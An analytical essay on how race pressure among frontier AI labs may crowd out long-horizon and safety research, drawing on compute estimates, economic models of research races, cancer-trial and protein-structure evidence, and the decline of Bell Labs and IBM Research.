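# How race pressure changes what frontier AI labs choose to research

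## What frontier labs research, and what would count as crowding out

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Frontier labs sell access to their models and do much of the field's research, including research on preventing AI systems from causing harm. They compete hard for customers, staff and chips. Some former employees and outside critics argue that this competition crowds out work that is slow to pay off, or that makes systems safer without making them sell better. Company executives deny this. The dispute is hard to judge without definitions, because "crowding out" can mean more than one thing, and because labs also close teams for reasons unrelated to competition.

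### The labs and the inputs they share out

The scarcest input is compute, the processing time on specialised chips that experiments, training and products all use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs use, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. One of the five is SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and later renamed (The Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*).

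| Lab | Form | Compute, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Google | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

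The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips, and outsiders can only guess what share goes to the frontier lab. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to weigh both does not require a set amount of any kind of research.

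Frontier labs' compute has grown very fast but is still scarce. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Yet in March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) described all the frontier companies as short of processing power for both research and commercial work. A chip that is answering customers' questions cannot run an experiment at the same time. Within research and development, Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of a released model uses only a small fraction of the compute, so experiments mostly compete with each other for chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, about 70% of it on compute, with about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving users.

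Researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before a project can start, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Their research therefore also depends on the attention of a few managers. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company must not let "side quests" distract it, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Axios reported that in the same month Sam Altman, the chief executive, handed oversight of safety and security to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres.

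Senior researchers are the remaining bottleneck. AI agents are making ordinary research labour more plentiful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation. But people still set the broad directions, and labs bid against one another for those who do it well. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz went from the start-up Thinking Machines back to OpenAI, and then to Meta in August 2026. Product deadlines can also affect when researchers move. Andrew Tulloch delayed leaving Meta until it had launched its Muse models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

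### Four kinds of work

Much of this effort goes into improving the main model, the general-purpose system on which most of a lab's business depends. Time pressure seems to have affected OpenAI's GPT-5, whose final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that a larger effort would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure.

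Product work turns models into things that people use and pay for, such as OpenAI's Sora app, which let users insert themselves into short AI-generated videos.

Long-horizon research is work that falls outside the current product line and has an uncertain payoff, probably years away. A good example is continual learning, which aims to build a model that keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to pursue it there. He left in January 2026, saying he wanted to do types of research that were hard to do at the company.

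Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find, measure or prevent serious harm from them. In mechanistic interpretability, for instance, researchers try to translate a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, into concepts that a person can follow. Published definitions of safety research differ on borderline cases, so counts of it differ too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) includes work against large-scale misuse of AI by people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* excludes misuse and covers only unintended effects of the systems themselves. A team that stops a chatbot from helping with weapons would therefore appear only in the first count.

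The four kinds overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more useful, so every lab had a commercial reason to fund it. Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Some safety research, such as theoretical work on how goal-directed agents behave, is also long-horizon research.

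Long-horizon research can also overlap with work on the main model, and then whether it is being crowded out depends on how the work is classified. Ten current and former OpenAI employees described a shift of resources away from experimental work and towards the language models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this, saying that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. He pointed to a roadmap towards an automated researcher. If OpenAI builds that researcher out of its language models, the same experiments serve both the long-term goal and the next release. Chen's claim is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, unless he meant research compute alone. No publicly available figures separate long-horizon experiments from near-term ones.

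### Race pressure

Race pressure is the loss a lab expects if a rival reaches the next model, product or customer first. It depends on how likely the lab thinks the rival is to get there first and how much the lab expects to lose if that happens, so labs in the same market can face quite different levels of pressure.

Several labs think they could lose a great deal by falling behind. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company that expects an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models come to do the research behind the next models, and that it will not slow down unilaterally. A lab that believes this has reason to treat a delay of a few months as a permanent defeat.

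Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's real protection was the habits of its hundreds of millions of users, and that having the best model was the wrong thing to worry about. If she is right, OpenAI could fall behind on a model without losing much, and it has less reason to let the race shape its research than its executives seem to assume. But executives act on what they believe, so the race may still shape the research even if they are wrong.

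### Crowding out: levels and shares

Crowding out is a fall in one kind of research caused by resources moving to another. The fall can be absolute, meaning less of the work gets done, or relative, meaning the work makes up a smaller share of a growing total.

A hypothetical lab has 500 employees, 50 of whom do safety research. Some years later it has 2,500 employees, 100 of them in safety. The number of safety researchers has doubled, but their share of staff has fallen from 10% to 4% because total staff grew fivefold. The company and its critics could therefore each cite an accurate figure. The lab's hiring reveals more about its recent choices, since only 50 of the 2,000 people it added, or 2.5%, went to safety.

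The number of safety researchers matters more for work like a mathematical proof, which needs about as many people in a large company as in a small one. Their share of staff matters more for checking what other teams build, because there is more to check as those teams build more. In the hypothetical lab, each safety researcher used to have nine colleagues in other jobs and now has 24.

Real labs grow quickly enough for the distinction between research's share of resources and the amount it receives to matter. Anthropic, only five years old, had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. At OpenAI, as at the invented lab, research's share of compute fell while the amount it received grew a great deal. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. But the fleet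 grew from roughly 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and half of the later fleet is more than twice the whole of the earlier one.

A topic's share of research can also collapse across a whole field, not only within a lab's budget. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts the field's safety papers by topic and finds that agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% of them in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Unless the total number of safety papers grew about 29-fold, the number on agent foundations fell too. Shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the direction is clear. The paper connects the decline to the field's move towards large language models, but the shares cannot show whether competition between labs contributed to that move.

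A falling share alone is not crowding out, because the definition also requires a cause. If the hypothetical lab paid its new sales staff out of the revenue they brought in, safety research may have lost nothing. But if the new product teams took chips that safety researchers were waiting for, safety research lost computing power even though its headcount doubled. Race pressure played a part only if the lab would have chosen differently with its rivals further behind.

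### Other explanations, and how to check them

When a lab closes a team or stops publishing on a topic, three checks help establish whether race pressure was the reason: how the timing compares with rivals' releases, where the staff and compute went, and what labs with less at stake in the race did.

The timing of a lab's decision is weaker evidence of race pressure than it looks. One former OpenAI employee spoke of companies wanting to have the best model every quarter. If five labs each released a model every quarter, a release would come about every two and a half weeks, and almost any decision would fall close to one. Timing is stronger evidence when an executive names the rival, as Simo did when she called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call". Comparing labs is also difficult, because all five are in the race. The closest comparison from outside it is a university group, which has no model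 to sell, or perhaps a lab whose parent company earns most of its money elsewhere.

The simplest alternative explanation to race pressure is a shortage of money. A lab that has run out of money cuts spending broadly, including on its main model, regardless of what its rivals have just released, while richer labs continue the same kind of work. Under race pressure, a lab spends more on its main model and less on something else. A shortage of money was a plausible explanation for xAI, which had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue around the time of the SpaceX deal, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). It hardly fits Anthropic, which has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. But even a rich lab can be short of chips, because securing compute "requires commitments", according to OpenAI's *A business that scales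 with the value of intelligence*, and a lab can't turn cash into a data centre within a month. The race can also cause the shortage of money, when a lab commits to enormous purchases to keep up.

Sometimes a lab drops a line of research because a different approach worked better. If so, a technical record should precede the decision, the staff should move to another approach to the same problem, and researchers outside the race should be losing interest too. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a model, fits well. The team published negative results and announced that it was giving the method lower priority, and Arb Research lists other interpretability work from the lab in the same year. Tworek's case is less clear. People familiar with the dispute said that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's specific approach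 and thought the existing language-model architecture more promising. That is a scientific reason, but one would expect the same judgement from a lab in a hurry, since a method that needs five years looks worse the sooner results are due. Pachocki's side would be stronger if a university group had examined the same idea and dropped it.

Companies also reorganise for reasons other than race pressure. In April 2026 OpenAI redistributed several executives' duties because some of them were stepping back for their health, as Axios reported in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). A reorganisation with an internal cause like this should leave the teams under those executives with their staff and chips. If a team's compute moves to the main model within a few months, that cause becomes a much less convincing explanation. Similar transfers at labs with no such upheaval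 would weaken it further.

Labs may also withhold a paper for security reasons. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing some methods for resisting attacks would teach attackers how to get round them, while interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish. If security is the reason, papers should be missing in particular subjects whatever rivals are doing, and university researchers with the same worry should hold back too. If the reason is commercial, papers should be missing wherever a method would help a competitor build a better model. Commercial secrecy is a result of race pressure, but it affects what labs publish, and the research itself may be continuing undiminished. Some research also goes unpublished only because nobody wanted to write it up.

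Finally, the work may have moved to another team. OpenAI shut the Sora app but said its research team would continue to work on world simulation, or models of how physical objects behave, for robotics. The company was also narrowing its focus as competition from Anthropic and Google increased, so a lab can move work to another team and be responding to race pressure at the same time. The best sign that work has survived a move is later papers by the same people, on the same problem and with comparable compute. Without such papers, it is hard to check a claim that the work has continued. Arb Research records that Meta describes its safety work as "integrated into" capabilities research, and it lists several safety papers from Meta in 2025, so the work had not stopped. But an integrated team has no separate headcount or compute budget that an outsider could track from year to year.

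## Why a race favours research that pays off soon

### Underinvestment without a race

Companies would probably spend too little on basic research even if they weren't racing. Richard Nelson explained why in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), as did Kenneth Arrow in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Their argument rests on appropriability, or how much of a discovery's value the firm that paid for it can keep. The rest is spillover, which goes to others, including rivals. A firm deciding whether to fund a project weighs the full cost against only its own share of the value. If a project costs 10 and creates 40 of value, a firm that can keep a fifth of that value expects 8 and turns the project down.

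A company that funds basic research may not profit from it, because nobody knows in advance which inventions it will help. The results may be useful mainly in an industry the company has never worked in. Nelson expected companies with many lines of business to fund more basic research, since they have more places to use the results. Arrow pointed out that the knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until she has heard it, and by then she has it for free. He expected underinvestment to be greatest in the most basic research. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that society's return on innovation in general is about twice the innovator's.

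Nelson mostly stood by his argument in a later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, but he conceded that firms can patent some basic results and have done so. Companies also have reasons to pay for research they can't fully own. According to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, taking part in a research community may be the best way for a firm to keep up with it. Appropriability explains why a company does less basic research than society would want, but not why it would do even less when a rival speeds up.

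### A worked example

A race adds the danger that a rival makes a project worthless before it is finished. Suppose the chance of this is h each year, and a lab with one team has two possible projects, a quick one worth 30 after one year and a long one worth 100 after four. The quick project has an expected value of 30(1 − h). The long project has to survive all four years, so its expected value is 100(1 − h)⁴.

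| Yearly chance of losing to a rival (h) | Value of the quick project | Value of the long project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 10% | 27.0 | 65.6 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 41.0 |
| 33% | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| 40% | 18.0 | 13.0 |

The two values are equal when 100(1 − h)³ = 30, so h is about 33%. Below that the lab should choose the long project, and above it the quick one, even though the science is the same in every row of the table. At the break-even point, each extra year of waiting reduces the project's value by a third, as it would if the lab had to borrow at about 50% annual interest. At an h of 40%, the long project would have to be worth about 139 to match the quick one.

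The example leaves out the cost of the projects and ordinary interest. It also compares one quick project with one long one. A team that could do a new quick project every year would earn 120 in four years even without rivals, so it would never choose the long project. The race therefore changes the decision only if good quick projects are scarce.

The assumption that a beaten lab gets nothing matters even more. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) studied biologists racing to publish protein structures and found that the losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If a beaten lab could keep 30% of the payoff, the long project would be the better choice at every level of h short of certain defeat, because even a lab certain to lose would earn 30, the most that the quick project can ever earn. The example therefore fits a market where customers quickly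 switch to whoever is ahead. It fits OpenAI less well if Jenny Xiao is right that its users' habits protect it.

Finally, h is constant in the example and the same for both projects. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race in which results arrive with a lag and investment rises and falls over time. The risk of losing also depends on which project rivals choose, since they may all pursue one and ignore the other.

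### Why rivals crowd into the same projects

Hopenhayn and Squintani study how competing researchers spread out over many open problems. They hold the total number of researchers fixed, which is a reasonable approximation for frontier labs while chips and senior researchers are scarce. They also assume that innovators keep the full social value of what they find. Any waste in their model therefore comes from competition, not from the spillovers that concerned Nelson and Arrow.

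A case with two researchers shows the mechanism. One researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8. Two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2, which is less than double because they partly duplicate each other's work. Suppose one problem is worth 3 and the other 1.5. If the researchers split up, the expected total is 3/8 × 4.5, or about 1.69. If both choose the more valuable problem, it is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, so splitting up is better for society.

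But the second researcher does better by joining the first. Her half share of the better problem is worth 0.75, while the lesser problem would give her only 3/8 × 1.5, or 0.56. Half of that 0.75 comes from the first researcher, whose expected payoff drops from 1.125 to 0.75 when she joins him, but she has no reason to count his loss.

Crowding also uses up the good problems too early. In the paper's example, where the lesser problem is worth 1, splitting up and crowding together produce the same total of 1.5 in a single period. Over two periods, splitting up produces slightly more, 2.55 against 2.50. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year can still be solved next year, but a researcher who expects a rival to solve it first has little reason to wait.

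Suppose many researchers are choosing between problems, and m of them would have a chance P(m) of solving a problem worth z. Each expects to receive P(m)z/m, and people move between problems until that average is the same on every problem that anyone works on. Total value would be highest if P′(m)z, the value added by the last person to join, were the same across those problems instead. The average is higher than this because each extra person adds less than the one before. In the standard models of patent races, the difference is proportionally largest on the most crowded problems, so too many people work on them. In a rough calculation by Hopenhayn and Squintani, the best allocation produced up to about 20% more value than the competitive one.

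Researchers crowd into the problems with the highest expected return per researcher, which include easy problems as well as valuable ones. On this measure, the quick project in the worked example, at 30 a year, is more attractive than the long one, at 25. A long project with a big enough prize would also draw a crowd. The theory is about rivals choosing the same work, which will be short only when short projects offer the best return.

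The trouble arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem, and patents do not help because they only give a firm rights to a solution. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising research that is less profitable or less likely to succeed. They also find that crowding does no harm when researchers can move freely between problems and do not get in each other's way. Everyone then works on the best remaining problem until someone solves it, which is also best for society. Frontier labs probably don't meet these conditions, because labs that keep their experiments secret can hardly avoid repeating one another's work.

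*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) models firms that race towards easy projects even when harder ones are worth more, but that also take on difficult inventions if they can keep a larger share of the value. Labs in a race can therefore still have reason to do some hard research. The automated researcher on OpenAI's roadmap may be an example, because a lab could use such a system internally and keep most of the benefit. A lab can't keep the benefit of a theoretical result in this way if rivals can read it in a paper.

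A government would therefore need to know about the inventions that firms could have made but did not. Ordinary patents and prizes reward only what somebody has already invented. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), these policies may leave society worse off than doing nothing. Reducing the number of competitors only partly solves the problem. In a 2019 model by Moraga-González and colleagues, which Hopenhayn and Squintani review, a merger reduces overinvestment in the most profitable project, but firms still neglect the project that society needs more.

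### Rewards for work that managers can measure

These models treat a firm as if it made one decision about what to research. In a real lab, many people choose how to spend their time, and they respond to how their managers reward them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who has several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Her effort is limited, so working harder on one task leaves less for the others. A bonus for the measurable task encourages her to shift effort to it, and a larger bonus shifts more. The other tasks suffer, even though her employer values them and she is working as hard as before.

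A programmer may have to write new features and also check existing code for faults. Her manager can count the features at the end of the week, but a fault the programmer misses may not cause trouble for a year. If the company pays her a large bonus for each feature, it will get more features and less careful checking. On a fixed wage, she gains nothing by neglecting the checking. For this reason, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

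The model applies even without a competitor. Race pressure matters if it leads managers to reward measurable progress more strongly than they otherwise would. Managers can track benchmark scores, release dates and revenue within weeks or months, but they may need years to tell whether long-horizon research was worthwhile. At OpenAI, where researchers apply to executives for computing credits, the credits could have the same effect as a bonus. If executives give them mainly to projects that will have results before the next release, researchers will learn to propose such projects. Long-horizon research could then shrink even if no one decides to cut it.

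### Evidence from cancer drug trials

It is hard to test whether firms avoid long projects, because nobody records the projects they never start. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) got round this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* by studying cancer drugs. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer when the patients would live for many years anyway. They describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private firm paid for a 3-year trial in patients with advanced disease, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early disease.

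Patents make the delay expensive. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials in patients begin. A drug that spends 18 years in trials has at most two years of protection left.

Budish and colleagues matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Each 10-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which had five-year survival of about 10%, compared with just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which had survival of about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

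Early cancers might get fewer trials because they are harder to treat or offer a smaller market. Blood cancers help test these explanations because regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait for differences in survival. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. For patients with poor survival prospects, where using these measures saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it unlikely that blood cancers attract more research simply because they are easier to study.

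Society also prefers quick results, other things being equal, so the pattern alone does not show that firms are too impatient. Comparing publicly and privately funded trials gives better evidence. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials but about 13% fewer privately funded ones. The records did not name a sponsor for about half of the trials, although that would distort the comparison only if the gaps were related to survival. All six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer depended on public funding or on a substitute for survival data. Budish and colleagues estimate that patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long trials, though part of that loss comes from the slowness of the trials themselves rather than from firms' choices.

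The study measures the effect of delay, and Budish and colleagues deliberately leave races out of their model. They also can't say how much of the gap between public and private funding comes from short-sighted managers and how much from patents running out. Still, an expiring patent and a successful rival both shorten the time a firm has to profit from its work, and the drug companies' behaviour fits the worked example. The blood cancer case also suggests that long-horizon research is most likely to survive a race when a lab has an early measure of progress that its managers trust, because the lab can then justify continuing before it has the final result.

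### Evidence from races between scientists

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies real races among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and often compete to publish the same one first. The biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein. For 20,434 structures, nearly all the first of their kind in the archive, they used facts known beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite each one. They call this prediction the structure's potential.

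High-potential protein structures (90th percentile) were 60% more likely to be in a race than low-potential ones (10th percentile), at about 10% compared with 6%. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large loss for such a small gain in time. The quality gap also appeared among projects by the same lead researcher, so it isn't explained by careless scientists choosing important proteins. The difference in speed was similar in that comparison but no longer statistically significant.

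Important proteins could also be harder to work on, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of the structures, the estimated loss of quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also found that quality fell less steeply with potential in the work of structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less reason to race because they publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. In a survey experiment covering several fields, scientists reported that they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

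Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

These scientists crowded into important projects, as Hopenhayn and Squintani would expect, and then hurried. A frontier lab might likewise continue an important line of research but check the results less carefully, a possibility explored in formal models of safety in a race. However, the biologists were racing for credit rather than customers, so the effect may differ in size at companies. Economists have separately measured how competition affects companies' research.

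### Why a lab that is behind may take a long bet

Race pressure can also push a lab towards long or unusual research. Suppose that in the worked example the leading lab has almost finished the quick project, so a lab that is behind has a 70% chance of being beaten to it. Nobody else is attempting the long project, and the yearly risk of being beaten to that one is only 20%. For the lab that is behind, the quick project is now worth 9 and the long one 41. If it faced a 40% risk on both projects, it would choose the quick one.

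How far behind a lab is also matters. Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top* models firms that can innovate in an ordinary way or a "crazy" one. Making the crazy method cheaper leads a follower to try harder when it is far behind. A follower that is close behind tries less hard, because falling back now loses it less and pulling far ahead gains it less. In a 2018 model by Chen and colleagues, which Hopenhayn and Squintani also review, challengers take on too much uncertain research when patents are easy to get and too little when they are hard to get.

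At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had little more than a third of OpenAI's compute. It has less chance of winning by running the same experiments, so by this argument it should be more willing to try something different than a lab nearly level with OpenAI. But a long-term bet needs several years of funding, which is harder for a trailing lab to raise. A trailing lab can also copy the leader, and the spillovers that discourage basic research make copying easy. Long-term bets are therefore more likely from a lab that has a patient owner and cannot easily copy the leader's methods.

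## Why earlier industrial laboratories shrank or closed

Several large American companies paid scientists for decades to do research with no product in mind, and most of them later cut it back. Competition was one reason, but companies also cut research when shareholders want higher returns, when earlier inventions have earned little, or when a new chief executive changes the strategy. Five laboratories have good enough records to roughly distinguish these causes.

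### Bell Labs

Until 1984 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, and Bell Labs was its research and development arm. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* explains that AT&T could add a "research tax" to every call and sale. This income was secure because customers had no other telephone company to use. AT&T also owned the network, so it kept much of the value of any improvement to it. Research in the strict sense was always a small part of Bell Labs, employing about 1,300 of roughly 24,000 staff in the late 1990s.

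Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor, founded information theory and detected the radiation left over from the Big Bang, a discovery that a telephone company could not sell. By 2009, 13 Bell Labs scientists had shared seven Nobel Prizes, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009).

The 1984 break-up, which settled a government antitrust case, separated AT&T from its local telephone companies and left it competing for long-distance customers and equipment sales. William Brinkman, a vice-president at Bell Labs, described the effect on research there in a 1995 talk, *Research Restructuring and Assessment at AT&T*. Each business unit assessed the projects researchers had done with it, and these assessments went to the top of the company and determined the research budget. Research managers' salaries depended on improving their ratings.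 Brinkman kept a traditional merit review for basic science because he thought it very hard to measure with a number. James McGroddy, the head of IBM Research, told the same meeting that people in industry do whatever their managers measure, "no matter how silly it is", which is also what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

*Research Scope Narrows*, a press report from the mid-1990s, says that Bell Labs at first changed the direction of its research but not the amount it spent. The physical sciences fell from about 80% of the work to about half, while software and networking grew. Unless the budget rose by more than 60%, the physical sciences received less money as well as a smaller share. Some of the applied work paid off quickly. Brinkman estimated that a system for recognising what callers said to the operator saved AT&T $300 million a year, because it needed far fewer operators.

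In 1996 AT&T split again. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, a new company that made telephone equipment, and about a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T. Lucent's main laboratory for long-range physical research had about 140 researchers in the late 1990s, and nearly half of its projects were aimed more than 20 years ahead. Then the telecommunications industry slumped. By October 2001 Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). Part of the drop came from the transfer of 275 scientists to Agere, a components business that Lucent was spinning off, but Agere soon laid off many of them. Lucent still planned to spend 12–13% of its revenue on research and development, but its revenue had collapsed, so the same percentage paid for much less.

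Alcatel took over Lucent, the parent of Bell Labs, in 2006, and by 2008 basic physics research at Bell Labs had almost ended. The later counts come from Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007) and Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008), which relays a report from Nature.

| Date | Researchers | Group counted | Source |
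|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 300–400 | Physical sciences | Physics Today |
| Late 1990s | About 110 | Basic research in physical sciences | Physics Today |
| 2001 | About 60 | Basic research in physical sciences | Physics Today |
| Early 2007 | About 100 | Physical sciences | Physics Today |
| August 2008 | 4 | Fundamental physics department | Laser Focus World |

The 2001 and 2007 figures cover different groups, so the apparent rise between them is probably not real. The company also disputed that fundamental research had ended. Feder (2008), in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, quotes the company's vice-president of research as saying that about 20% of 850 staff were doing "undirected research", though across many technologies and not mainly in physics.

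Brinkman counted 26 physicists who had left over five years. Thirteen went to the country's top ten universities, seven went to the next ten, and the other six, whom the company had encouraged to leave, went to other universities. Their collaboration was harder to preserve. Philip Platzman, a theorist with 41 years at Bell Labs, said in 2001 that after Lucent sold its fibre-optics business, there was almost nobody down the hall to talk to about fibre optics.

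Bell Labs declined in two phases. In the first, competition changed which research AT&T thought worth paying for. A shortage of money does not explain this phase, because AT&T's total research budget had held up, but it looks like a much better explanation for the second. Anthony Tyson, an astrophysicist who worked at the lab for 37 years, said in the late 1990s that conditions for discovery might be better than at any time since the 1950s. In 2007, however, he said that the lab had produced its science because a monopoly owned it, and that it had gone downhill continuously since 1984. The staffing figures are consistent with both views. By the late 1990s the lab had lost well over half of its physical scientists, but those who remained could still take on very long projects.

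However, Bell Labs had depended on government policy. Regulators allowed AT&T to charge its customers for research until an antitrust case ended the arrangement. The loss of this protected monopoly explains the laboratory's decline better than competition alone, so Bell Labs is poor evidence that an ordinary company will fund basic physics until rivals force it to stop. Antitrust policy may also have encouraged companies to build laboratories in the first place, because a company that cannot safely buy its rivals has more reason to grow by inventing things. *Killing the Golden Goose* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) lists antitrust policy, growing competition and a larger supply of PhDs among the reasons that companies such as General Electric and DuPont invested in research.

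### IBM Research

IBM had no regulator to guarantee its income, but for decades its mainframes, the large computers that ran banks and government offices, provided income that was almost as dependable. According to a history quoted in Physics Today's *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden* (1993), the company's research and development spending rose from about 15% of net income in the 1940s to 50% in the 1960s. Its researchers invented the standard memory chip and a simpler, faster design for processors, and in the 1980s they won Nobel Prizes two years in a row.

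Success with mainframes made it harder for IBM to sell other inventions. John Cocke, the main creator of the RISC processor design, said that managers had "a goose that was laying golden eggs" and found it hard to pursue anything that competed with it. Sun and Hewlett-Packard brought RISC processors to market while IBM delayed. Personal computers and workstations then took customers away from mainframes, and in April 1993 IBM's new chairman, Louis Gerstner, conceded to shareholders that the company's survival was in question.

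IBM planned to cut the number of its physicists from about 330 to perhaps 220 in 1993. The research division had already shrunk from about 3,200 people to 3,000, and managers expected to cut another 12%. McGroddy told staff that "disconnected research", meaning basic research unrelated to IBM's products, could take no more than 3% of research spending.

The research division was cut less than the rest of IBM's research and development. McGroddy reduced its budget by 22% over two years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder*, while IBM cut nearly $2 billion, or almost 40%, from its total R&D budget of $5.1 billion. The division's share of the total therefore rose from about 11% to about 14%, though physicists lost out to other researchers within it.

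Gerstner had considered splitting IBM's research division among the business units. McGroddy, who expected a change of management, had prepared a report on the division's contributions to the company. When Gerstner asked for a description of each operation, McGroddy was the first executive to answer, and Gerstner visited his laboratory before any other IBM site outside headquarters. Gerstner later said this first impression persuaded him to keep the division whole.

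IBM offered departing researchers two weeks' pay for each year of service, and Physics Today expected the fractal mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot to accept. IBM let some physicists take equipment with them, including a machine for growing crystals one layer at a time. It encouraged others to move into software, which one eminent colleague called "software slavery". The research staff later grew to more than 3,000, according to an IBM spokesman quoted in Tech Monitor. That was 40% more than in the mid-1990s, which implies a low point of about 2,150. By 1999 IBM had also opened laboratories in Austin, Beijing and Delhi. But Jerry Woodall, a physicist who had left for a university, said managers had virtually eliminated curiosity-driven work unrelated to current business.

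Bernard Meyerson's silicon-germanium chips show how much can depend on a few people. After IBM officially dropped the research, he and some sympathetic managers kept it going with borrowed equipment. By 1999, IBM expected $1 billion in sales from the chips in 2001.

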